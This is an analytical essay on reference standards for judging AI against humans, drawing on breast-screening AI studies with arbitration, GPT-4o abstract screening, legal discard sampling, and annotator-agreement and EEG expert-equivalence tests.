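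Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. These were screen-detected cancers, found in the original screening round; interval cancers, diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one; and next-round cancers, found at the following screen about three years later. The table gives the AI pathway's results after arbitration, with the numbers of cancers found calculated from the published percentages.

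| Type of cancer | Number | AI pathway found | Sensitivity for this type | Sensitivity for this type and all those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 352 | 325 | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Interval | 136 | 12 | 8.8% | 69.1% |
| Next-round | 235 | 19 | 8.1% | 49.2% |

The pathway's decisions are the same in every row. The last column falls because each row adds cancers that the pathway mostly passed over.

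Kelly and colleagues report a similar drop for the software alone, from 91.3% on screen-detected cancers to 54.1% over 39 months. Their results also show that short follow-up can penalise a reader for finding cancers early. The software flagged about a quarter of both the 336 interval cancers and the 789 next-round cancers, some 280 women. Those flags are correct with 39 months of follow-up, but they would all have been false alarms if the study had counted only screen-detected cancers. Even then, specificity would have fallen only from 94.3% to 94.1%.

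Software can, however, flag a woman who has cancer without locating the cancer. In Warren and colleagues' data, the software flagged 27% of women with interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16%. A study that scores results by woman counts the other flagged women as correct detections too, even though an arbitrator who examined the marked area would have found no cancer there.

Some cancers found later were not missed at the original screen. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study, notes that some start between screens. Researchers can ask an expert panel to re-examine the old images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists did this for 46 interval cancers. They judged that the readers had missed 8 (17%) and that 19 (41%) had not been visible.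 The other 19 showed minimal signs, which the panel considered significant in 10 cases and non-specific in 9. The radiologists knew that each woman had later developed cancer, which makes a faint shadow easier to see. They may therefore have counted as visible some cancers that a reader would not notice in routine screening.

Follow-up also depends on someone recording the later diagnosis. At both London centres, the local database held fewer interval cancers than national records indicated. Warren and colleagues added cases from other years to make up the shortfall, and replaced most of the women who had a normal mammogram but no later screen to confirm it. Without those steps, the study would have treated some missed cancers as correct all-clears.

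Follow-up windows vary between studies. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, from Denmark, required follow-up until a cancer diagnosis, until the next screen or for at least two years. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, a Norwegian team reviewing high-scored mammograms from women without cancer required two further clear rounds, which could take six years. Sensitivities from these studies can't be compared directly. The same caution applies to live tests, where there is pressure to report early. When Kelly and colleagues ran their software silently at 12 screening sites, they used a three-month window, which was long enough to count the cancers that the current screening round found but far too short for most of the ones it missed.

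### Why the original readers score 100%

Before arbitration, Warren and colleagues' two human readers have a sensitivity of exactly 100% for screen-detected cancers, by definition. The analysis counts a cancer as found before arbitration if at least one reader flagged it, and a cancer could only become screen-detected if at least one of those same readers had flagged it. If both had cleared the woman, her cancer would have surfaced later, as an interval or next-round cancer. The same two readers have sensitivities of 15.4% and 12.8% for those cancers.

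Screen-detected cancers are the ones the original readers caught, so software tested on them can at best equal those readers, and each cancer it overlooks counts against it. Cancers that only the software noticed are excluded. A study that counts only screen-detected cancers is therefore biased against the software when comparing it with the readers, and its short follow-up makes the sensitivity of both look high.

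The human score falls to 92.6% after arbitration because Warren and colleagues had new pairs of readers arbitrate the cases. The new arbitrators dismissed about 26 of the 352 cancers, even though the original screening had led to their diagnosis. Repeating the arbitration for both pathways was fairer than comparing new decisions for the AI pathway with the original decisions, which had been used to define the right answers.

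### Human decisions as the right answer

Systematic reviewers face this problem in a purer form, because the reference standard is often just what earlier reviewers decided. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (Homiar, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could screen titles and abstracts. The team wrote its prompts between July and September 2024, the year OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the results describe a model now more than two years old.

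The records came from a living systematic review, one that its authors keep updating as new research appears. It covered drugs that act on dopamine as a treatment for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. The team used 1,045 records to develop the instructions and tested them on the rest of the original search and on two updates. They measured sensitivity against two different human decisions:

| Set of records | Studies people finally included | Share GPT-4o kept | Records people kept at title and abstract | Share GPT-4o kept |
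|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 60 | 100% | 290 | 91% |
| First update | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Second update | 2 | 100% | 12 | 58% |

The 58% means that GPT-4o kept 7 of 12 records, and the reviewers rejected all 5 of the others after reading the full papers. With so few records, the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 85%. People keep many doubtful records at this stage because the abstract doesn't show whether the paper qualifies, so a screener who discards some of them may not miss any relevant papers.

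The 100% is better evidence for a review team because it concerns the studies that would affect the review's conclusions. Most of that evidence comes from the original search, where 60 out of 60 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 94%. The updates add very little because they contained only three studies in total. GPT-4o's answers also varied slightly between runs. It screened 73 included records ten times each and wrongly excluded one of them in a single run.

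A larger sample would not remove another limit. A study could join the final 60 only if people had kept it at the title-and-abstract stage. If they had wrongly discarded an eligible trial, nobody would have read the full paper, and the trial would count as irrelevant. GPT-4o would then be marked wrong for keeping it and right for discarding it. The 100% therefore shows that GPT-4o kept every eligible study the reviewers had found, but it doesn't measure how many they had all missed. The crowd-platform trial, in which single screeners missed 13% of relevant studies, gives reason to expect some errors in human decisions.

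Grossman and Cormack (2020) argue in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that a sensitivity estimate is meaningless unless the standard is independent of the review being tested. In their deliberately absurd example from legal work, an exact copy of the reference labels would score 100% against those labels but no more than about 70% against a separate expert's labels, because competent people often disagree about which documents are relevant. Agreement tests also lack an independent standard when the labels come from the people the software might replace.

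### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, which may be among millions of emails. People can't read them all, so lawyers use keyword searches or software that learns from examples, known as technology-assisted review, to decide which documents a person should read.

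In a 1985 experiment that Grossman and Cormack describe, Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found about 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so the results looked good. They could have discovered the problem only by checking the documents they had not retrieved.

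In legal document review, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents and use the share that is relevant to estimate how many relevant documents were missed in the whole pile. The court opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* calls the discarded pile the "null set" and the relevant share of it "elusion". Courts have ordered such tests, for example in a January 2023 order in *O2COOL v. Deal Genius* that FindLaw reproduces in part.

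Suppose a review has found 800 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. An expert reads a random 1,500 of the discards and finds that 3 are relevant.

- Share of discards that are relevant: 3 / 1,500 = 0.2%
- Estimated number missed: 0.2% × 100,000 = 200
- Estimated sensitivity: 800 / (800 + 200) = 80%

The estimate is based on only three documents. An exact 95% interval for the relevant share runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%, or between 41 and 583 missed documents. Sensitivity could therefore be from 58% to 95%.

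| Discards sampled | Relevant documents in the sample | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 18% to 100% |
| 1,500 | 0 | 100% | 77% to 100% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 80% | 58% to 95% |
| 15,000 | 30 | 80% | 74% to 86% |

The top row shows why the interval is essential. If 0.2% of the discards are relevant, a sample of 100 will contain none of them about 82% of the time, and the review will appear to have missed nothing. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, notes that this gives people who test their own work a perverse incentive to take small samples. He also warns against the usual formula that extends an interval equally in both directions, which in the worked example would give a negative number of missed documents as the lower limit.

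Legal practice has not always handled this uncertainty well. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, large enough to estimate a percentage to within 2 points. Those points are a percentage of the whole discarded pile, so in the example they would equal 2,000 documents, more than twice the number the review had found. The actual interval is narrower when relevant documents are rare, but it still leaves sensitivity uncertain by far more than 2 points.

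A discard sample can also miss errors made elsewhere in the process. The order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018) addresses this by requiring samples from three groups: 500 documents that the review had marked relevant, 500 that human reviewers had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had kept from human readers. An expert judges all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) says lawyers still frequently cite the protocol as a model.

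The extra samples can change the sensitivity estimate. If the expert in the worked example confirmed only 90% of the 800 documents as relevant, the review would have found 720 relevant documents. If reviewers had also rejected 5,000 documents by hand and 1% of those were relevant, they would have missed another 50. Sensitivity would then be 720 / (720 + 50 + 200), or 74%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, a trade association for legal document specialists, recommends sampling all three piles for this reason.

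Even this protocol starts after any keyword search, and the order assumes that the collection was complete by then. If the keywords caught only 70% of the relevant documents and the later review kept 70% of those, overall sensitivity would be 49%.

The Chicago court applied its protocol to human review as well as to software. When no software was involved, the protocol called for a sample of 2,500 documents that human reviewers had discarded. The court described a recall estimate of about 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but did not treat the number as decisive. The content of the missed documents also mattered, since missing a duplicate does little harm. The figure reflects how often lawyers disagree about relevance, so it would be a mistake to use it as a target for detecting cancer.

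A systematic review team could adopt the method easily, because checking a discarded record only takes reading. But wrongly discarded studies can be so rare that a random sample misses them all. In the review of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, people discarded about 20,800 records at the first stage and ended with 25 eligible studies. If they had wrongly discarded 5 other eligible studies, a random sample of 1,500 discarded records would contain none of them about 69% of the time.

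### What each standard can support

| Reference standard | Can support | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | A count of cancers that came to light within the window, including some that every reader missed | A claim that all of them were visible at the time, or that no others remain |
| Expert panel | A judgement on whether a careful reader could have spotted a known cancer | A count of errors among cases that the panel never saw |
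| Original human decision | A claim that the software keeps what people kept | A claim about cases that people missed |
| Discard sample | A range for the number missed, including cases that both people and software discarded | A precise figure when true cases are rare, or a reliable one when the person judging the sample is often wrong |

Researchers can combine these standards. In a screening study, they can report sensitivity separately for each type of cancer and have a panel review the interval cancers. A review team can have an expert judge every record on which people and software disagree, without telling the expert which of them kept it, and also judge a random sample of the records that both discarded.

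## Agreement with human reviewers as a ground for replacement

Whether an essay deserves a 4 or a 5, or whether a comment is abusive, is a matter of judgement. Trained people often disagree, and no later result, such as a diagnosis, will show who was right. Researchers who want to replace one of these people with an AI system therefore ask whether the system agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

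Exam providers faced this question early, when they began replacing one of an essay's two human markers with software. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed three thresholds. The software's agreement with a human marker should be at least 0.70 on quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. That agreement should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers. The average scores from software and people should differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations. If two human markers agree at 0.85, software that agrees with a human marker at 0.73 meets the first threshold but fails the second, because the gap is 0.12.

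Fixed thresholds are easy to apply, but they don't account for sampling error, and the 0.70 threshold has no special meaning for other tasks. Newer methods keep the comparison with human agreement and add a significance test.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, wrote their test for researchers who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to label data. An annotator is a person who does such labelling. At least three annotators label the same sample, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test then has five steps:

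1. Leave one annotator out.
2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person left out. Whichever of the two has the higher share is closer to the group. (For numerical ratings, the test uses the distance from the others' ratings.)
3. Calculate ρ_f, the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and ρ_h, the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
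4. Use a paired t-test to see whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε. The term ε is an allowance for the money and effort that the model saves.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Each comparison is a non-inferiority test with ε as its margin. Because ties cancel out, ε is the net share of items on which the model may do worse than the person. Suppose that on 100 items the person is closer to the group on 12, the model on 8, and they tie on 80. Then ρ_h is 92% and ρ_f is 88%, so the model is 4 points behind, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The model fails with an ε of 0.1 (p = 0.09) and passes with an ε of 0.2 (p < 0.001).

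Much therefore depends on the allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They reason that experts are more expensive and that unreliable annotators call for a stricter test. But these values make the test most lenient where the human judgement being replaced is best. For a safety check, ε should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, which Calderon and colleagues list as one possible basis for choosing it.

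They ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. In the tenth, experts compared pairs of chatbot answers. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The choice of ε mattered as much as the model. Above 0.3, nearly every model passed on every dataset, and below 0.05, nearly every model failed.

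### AltRA-Test: swapping one label on each item

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which often doesn't happen in large projects. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that needs only several human labels per item, regardless of who gave them. It shares three authors with the earlier paper.

It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The test uses a bootstrap, which means that it draws many random samples from the data to see how much a result varies. Each round goes as follows:

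1. Draw items at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the dataset.
2. For each item, draw k of its human labels, normally three.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the human labels.
4. Calculate alpha for the all-human panels (R_h) and for the mixed panels (R_m).

The model passes if R_m − R_h + ε is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds. The margin is calculated afresh in each round:

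ε = 0.1 × (3/k) × (1 − R_h)

With three labels per item, disagreement on the mixed panel may be up to a tenth higher than among humans alone. If R_h is 0.60, human disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's disagreement may rise to 0.44 and its agreement may fall to 0.56.

The factor 3/k makes the margin shrink as the panel grows. Agreement is an average over pairs of labels, and the model's label is in only 2/k of the pairs, which is two of the three pairs on a panel of three but nine of the 45 on a panel of ten. A poor model therefore lowers average agreement less on a larger panel.

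For example, suppose two people disagree on 20% of items, a person and the model disagree on 25%, and chance disagreement is 50%. R_h is then 1 − 20/50 = 0.60 for a panel of any size. Leaving sampling error aside, the same model gives these results:

| Panel size | R_m | Loss | With a fixed margin of 0.04 | With the shrinking margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.067 | Fails | Fails (0.040) |
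| 6 | 0.567 | 0.033 | Passes | Fails (0.020) |
| 10 | 0.580 | 0.020 | Passes | Fails (0.012) |

With a fixed margin, a research team could get a failing model through by recruiting more people.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated labels, where they knew the right answers. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each model used its best prompt. Results depended most on the task, with every model passing at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews and none passing at rating how persuasive an argument was.

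One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, came with independent labels. Human annotators were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is the best evidence in either paper that agreement can track accuracy. However, the photographs show ten equally common kinds of object, so the result is weak evidence about rare cases.

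Because the margin grows with human disagreement, a model can pass easily when the human panel hardly agrees. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when R_h is at least 0.2. That threshold seems low for a safety check, since people at that level disagree 80% as often as chance would predict.

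A model can also pass overall while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators. On a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when the panels came from all 123 annotators. Only one of the four passed within every one of 13 demographic groups, and the other three all failed among Latinx annotators.

### Three rival tests for seizures in newborns

Doctors use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to look for seizures in newborn babies, who often show no outward signs of them. Experts disagree about which stretches of a recording count as a seizure. Several developers have claimed their software is equivalent to an expert, but they have used different tests. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) compares three families of test. Two of its four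 authors work for CergenX, a Dublin company.

They simulated two kinds of raters, "experts" who followed a known truth closely and others who were inaccurate. Each of the 116 datasets had 30 raters, with between 1 and 29 experts. A good test should pass the experts and fail the others. The accuracy figures below give more weight to datasets with more experts, and a test that passed every rater would score 66%.

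| Test | A rater passes if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Panel replacement | Agreement within the panel hardly falls when the rater takes each member's place in turn | 96–99% |
| Agreement with the consensus | The rater agrees with the majority at least as well as the panel members agree with each other, or the two confidence intervals overlap | 84–88% |
| Pairwise comparison | With each member in turn as the standard, the rater's score stays within the range of differences between members | 66–69% |

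The pairwise test hardly distinguished experts from non-experts. Its margin is the largest shortfall between any two panel members, so one poor member makes the test easier for everyone to pass.

The consensus test is easier to pass in a small study, because small studies tend to have wide intervals and overlapping intervals are a form of "no significant difference". The test also favours the software, because a majority is usually more accurate than its individual members. If three people are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 82% of items, while a fourth rater of the same quality would agree with their majority on about 88%.

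Accuracy also varied within a family. The 96–99% figure is for panel replacement averaged over all the swaps, with Fleiss' kappa as the chance-corrected measure. When a rater needed to match only one panel member, accuracy fell to 66%. With Gwet's AC1 instead of Fleiss' kappa, accuracy was 99% on balanced data but 80–85% when clear samples outnumbered seizure samples by 25 to 1.

The tests also gave conflicting results on real software when Kljajic and colleagues applied them to a published, open-source seizure detector from 2019. The detector passed the consensus test but clearly failed the panel replacement test, where the lower limit for the change in agreement was −0.176 and the margin allowed only −0.077. A developer who could choose the test after seeing the data could therefore pick one that the software passes, so the protocol should name the test, the measure of agreement and the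 margin in advance.

### From agreement to replacement, one premise at a time

Written out in full, the argument for replacing a reviewer on these grounds has four premises:

1. What human reviewers agree on is usually right.
2. The model agrees with the reviewers about as well as they agree with each other.
3. A model that does so makes about as many mistakes as a reviewer, and mistakes that are no more serious.
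4. A model with that record can do the reviewer's job.

All the tests above are tests of premise 2. The other three need separate evidence.

Premise 1 is uncertain when the answer depends on who is on the panel. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) studied 604 EEGs from adults in hospital. Electrographic status epilepticus is continuous or near-continuous seizure activity that needs urgent treatment. Five experts read every recording. Between 4 and 18 recordings counted as showing the condition, depending on which three experts formed the majority.

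Reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items violate a rule, and all three reviewers miss the same four. A model that finds all ten would lower the panel's alpha from 1.00 to 0.82 and fail AltRA-Test, while a model that misses the same four would leave alpha at 1.00. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with people.

The example for premise 3 uses the same 1,000 items, but now all three reviewers correctly flag the 10 violations and nothing else. One model flags nothing. Another flags all 10 violations and 10 items that are fine. Each model disagrees with the reviewers on 10 items.

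| | Model that flags nothing | Model with 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reviewers | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Violations found | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Alternative annotator test, ε = 0.2 | Passes | Passes |
| The same test, reweighted for rare labels | Fails | Passes |
| Panel alpha after the swap (1.00 before) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AltRA-Test | Fails | Fails |

The model that flags nothing is useless as a check, yet it passes the standard alternative annotator test against three perfect reviewers. It ties with each of them on 990 items and loses on 10, which puts it 1 percentage point behind when the test allows 20. It would also pass with an ε of 0.05. A random sample of 100 of these items would contain no violations about 35% of the time.

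In Calderon and colleagues' data, experts had rated the factual consistency of news summaries from 1 to 5, and 89% of the ratings were a 5. Mistral, one of the weaker models in the study, passed the study's test on this question because it was the only model that also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always answered 5 would pass too.

In the EEG study, the majority of experts found the dangerous condition in 8 of the 604 recordings. One expert recognised only one of the eight but raised no false alarms, and so agreed with the majority on 597 recordings, or 98.8%. The AI system recognised seven of the eight and raised about 36 false alarms, for an agreement of about 94%. Ceribell, which makes the system, employs some of the study's authors. False alarms can lead to harmful treatment, but overall agreement is still a poor basis for choosing between these two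 readers, because it ranks the expert who missed seven emergencies well above the AI system.

Agreement among the experts also does not show that they could recognise the condition. At least 80% of them gave the same answer on 582 of the 604 recordings, but that answer was yes for only two of them, so nearly all the agreement was about patients who did not have the condition.

Premise 4 depends on the assumption that a reviewer's job is to produce one more label. In *SIFTING*, Hess, van Veenendaal and colleagues (2026) tested a program that stages lung tumours from radiology reports. Three of the authors work at Axana, the company behind the program. Four specialists independently staged the tumours in 130 reports. Average pairwise agreement was 81.6% among the specialists and 82.2% when the program replaced one of them at random, so the program passed by 0.6 percentage points.

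The specialists then discussed their disagreements, which raised the number of reports with a unanimous stage from 77 to 118. The program's stage could be compared with the agreed one on 115 of these reports. It was wrong on 12, and in five of those it understated how advanced the cancer was. The program could replace one specialist working alone, but the test did not cover the discussion, where the specialists corrected many of their first answers. A second reviewer also catches the first one's mistakes, and average agreement does not measure how often a model would do that.

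### The case for agreement

Defenders of these tests can fairly reply that every evaluation rests on human judgement when there is no independent truth to check against. Organisations already hire and train reviewers by checking whether they agree with colleagues. It would be odd to require proof that the model is accurate when nobody has such proof for the reviewers. An AI system that agrees with each reviewer more closely than the reviewers agree with each other has passed a harder test than many human reviewers face.

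They can add that the example of 1,000 items works only against crude measures. A chance-corrected measure catches the model that flags nothing, as alpha's fall from 1.00 to 0.50 shows. Calderon and colleagues propose a different correction, weighting each item in inverse proportion to how common its label is. Each violation then counts about 100 times as much as an ordinary item, and the model that flags nothing falls 50 points behind. Calderon and colleagues also say that researchers in high-stakes fields can require a model to beat more than half of the annotators.

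Both tests were also designed for labelling research data, where the aim is to reproduce the judgments annotators share. If a researcher needs to know roughly what share of 50,000 reviews are positive, a few unusual mistakes do little harm, so agreement is sensible to test.

These replies justify using agreement to reject bad models and to label data cheaply. They are less convincing for a check that exists to catch rare, serious cases. Even with the reweighting, a model that missed two of the ten violations would narrowly pass with an ε of 0.2, although all three reviewers had found both. Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 items to about 40 by Calderon and colleagues' formula, because half of the result now depends on only 10 violations.

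Many tasks with no obvious correct answer still allow a better standard than reviewers' first judgments. Hess and colleagues' specialists produced one by discussing their disagreements. A team that wants to replace a reviewer could also have an outside expert judge the disputed items and a sample of the agreed ones, as in the blind check for systematic reviews, and then report sensitivity and specificity instead of a single agreement score. Estimating those rates takes far more than 50 to 100 items. If violations make up 1% of cases, a random sample needs about 10,000 items to include 100 violations.

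## Tests on past cases and the effect of arbitration

Breast screening services record each reader's decision, and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. Researchers can therefore go back to old mammograms, replace the second reader's decision with the software's, and work out what would have happened to each woman. This tests replacement far better than measuring agreement with reviewers, but the records don't show how arbitration would have settled new disagreements between the software and the first reader.

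### Swapping one reading for another

In a test on past cases, replacing the second reader with the software is simple for most women. If the first reader and the software both clear a woman, she gets the all-clear. If both flag her, she is called back, or a panel considers her case at centres that arbitrate every flag. If they disagree, the case needs arbitration, and the old record often doesn't include an arbitration decision. For example, when the software flags a woman whom both original readers cleared, no panel ever discussed her images.

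Some researchers stop at this point. Kelly and colleagues, whose counts before arbitration gave the software a large lead, modelled the swap this way and estimated that it would raise cancer detection by 17.7%. Others simulate the arbitrator. Sharma and Ng did so in an earlier study and estimated that arbitration would rise from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases while the total human workload fell by 30.0% to 44.8%. Having people arbitrate the cases afresh, with the software's output in front of them, takes the most work.

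The expense is worthwhile because a flag only matters if the arbitrators accept it. If they dismiss it, a correct flag doesn't help a woman whose cancer both readers missed, and a false alarm does no harm. The software's own sensitivity can therefore overstate how well the pathway performs, and its own specificity can understate it.

### Fresh arbitration at two London centres

Warren and colleagues selected 25,000 women from each of two centres, most of them screened in 2016. They analysed 45,602 after excluding those whose images the software could not process and a few with unclear records. The human pathway used the decisions of the original first and second readers, and the AI pathway replaced the second reader's decision with the software's.

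Under the centres' own rules, 3,449 cases in the human pathway and 5,283 in the AI pathway needed arbitration. Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers, working in pairs, reviewed all 8,732. They looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then at the original readers' opinions. For AI cases, they saw the first reader's opinion and the boxes the software had drawn around suspicious areas, but no score for the case or for any box. New panels also arbitrated the human pathway, so the same people judged cases from both pathways under the same conditions.

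| After arbitration | Human pathway | AI pathway | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% | +1.2 points (−0.7 to 3.2) |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% | +0.3 points (0.0 to 0.6) |
| Positive predictive value | 18.0% | 20.0% | +1.9 points (1.0 to 2.9) |
| Call-back rate | 4.2% | 3.9% | −0.3 points (−0.6 to 0.0) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 | Not significant |

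The AI pathway met the 5-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity. Both sensitivities are low because of the 39-month follow-up.

The small gain in specificity came from one centre. Specificity rose from 96.4% to 97.0% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and stayed at 96.6% at the centre that arbitrated every flag. The arbitration rule probably explains this difference. At the first centre, a woman is called back without a panel review if both readers flag her. The published figures imply that this happened to roughly 750 women in the human pathway but only about 360 in the AI pathway, so panels in the AI pathway could dismiss many more false alarms. Kelly and colleagues list both London services as ones where the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Seeing it may have made human readers agree more often, whereas the software made its decision without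 it.

### What the panels removed

Before arbitration, the AI pathway had found considerably more cancers. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. A cancer counts as found before arbitration if either reader, human or software, had flagged the woman.

| Type of cancer | Number | Human pathway, before | Human pathway, after | AI pathway, before | AI pathway, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
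| Screen-detected | 352 | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) |
| Interval | 136 | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
| Next-round | 235 | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| All | 723 | 403 (55.7%) | 347 (48.0%) | 473 (65.4%) | 356 (49.2%) |

Before arbitration, the AI pathway flagged 70 more cancers than the human pathway, a gain of 17%, which is almost exactly what Kelly and colleagues had modelled. After arbitration, it found 9 more, a gain of 2.6%. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

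Google's publicity gave more prominence to the software's own performance. Matias and Shetty (2026) wrote in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* that the research shows AI's potential to detect 25% of the interval cancers that conventional methods had missed. That figure is for the software alone, at five services. In the two-centre study, after people had arbitrated, the AI pathway found 12 of 136 interval cancers and the human pathway found 8. Only this second result measures what a screening service would gain by replacing a reader.

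The panels also raised the AI pathway's specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which cut the number of healthy women called back from about 5,300 to about 1,400.

### The 93 overruled flags

In 93 women with cancer, the software had flagged the case and the panel overruled it. Thirteen of these cancers were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, in 84 of the women. Warren and colleagues compared those locations with the software's boxes:

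| What the software marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other areas | 20 |
| One of several cancers | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

One reading of these results is that people dismissed real findings. The software had marked a cancer in 48 of the 84 women, and in half of those there was no other box to distract the panel. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the AI cases they arbitrated. They also didn't trust it much in general, and in a survey at the end, 15 of 21 chose "somewhat trusted", the second-lowest of five options.

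The other reading is that the panels had no sound reason to act on the flags. In 36 women the box was in the wrong place, so an arbitrator who examined it carefully would have been right to see no cancer there. The software drew an average of 1.27 false boxes per case among the overruled cancers, compared with 0.52 among all the cancers. It also could not compare a mammogram with the previous one, and a shadow that has not changed in three years is usually less worrying. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, and in about two-thirds of those cases the arbitrators said they had changed their decision because of them.

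The panels also dismissed 2,307 of the software's flags on women without cancer, about 25 for every correct flag they dismissed. If they had called back all 2,400 women whose flags they dismissed, 3.9% would have had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, compared with 20% of the women whom the AI pathway did call back. Only about half of the cancers in the dismissed group were clearly in a place that the software had marked. The panels were therefore right to dismiss these flags as a group, but they couldn't pick out the few correct ones.

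Distrust of software can't be the whole explanation either, because the panels also dismissed most human flags on the same kinds of cancer. Of the 51 interval and next-round cancers that at least one human reader had flagged, they dismissed 30 (59%), compared with 93 of 124 (75%) in the AI pathway. The gap may be due to distrust, fainter cancers, badly placed boxes or some mixture, and the study cannot separate these causes.

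The study could have measured distrust directly by labelling the software's boxes as a colleague's opinion for some panels and comparing how often panels accepted them under each label. Warren and colleagues suggest changes to the software, such as showing how confident it is in each box, naming the type of abnormality and using earlier mammograms. These might help with the 48 cancers that the software had marked at least partly correctly, but would do little for the other 36 unless it also became better at finding the right place.

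### How much reading time the swap saves

Replacing the second reader halves the number of readings, but extra arbitration offsets part of this reduction. Two people also still have to read the images of 4,354 women because the software could not process them. Each arbitration counts as five readings in the table, following Warren and colleagues.

| | Human pathway | AI pathway | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
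| Readings, for women the software could process | 91,204 | 45,602 | −50% |
| Readings, for all women | 99,912 | 54,310 | −46% |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 | +53% |
| Total time in readings, for women the software could process | 108,449 | 72,017 | −34% |
| Total time in readings, for all women | 117,157 | 80,725 | −31% |

Warren and colleagues report a larger saving of about 40%, or 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. Those figures match the table's data only if the time saved is divided by the time the human pathway spends on screen readings, excluding arbitration. With arbitration included, the saving is about a third. The last row omits arbitration for the women whom the software could not process. That time would be the same in both pathways, so including it would lower the percentage slightly. Kelly and colleagues included arbitration in the total for their own model and found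 a saving of 32%. The 36–44% range is nevertheless more widely cited, and Xi and Golden (2026) repeat it in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* as the reduction in overall reading time.

The factor of five comes from an NHS study published in 2005, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and a single reading took 25 seconds. With those timings, the swap would save about 317 hours of reading for the 45,602 women and add about 67 hours of arbitration. This time saving is fairly robust, since an arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a reading to cancel it. If an arbitration took ten times as long, the saving would be about 20%.

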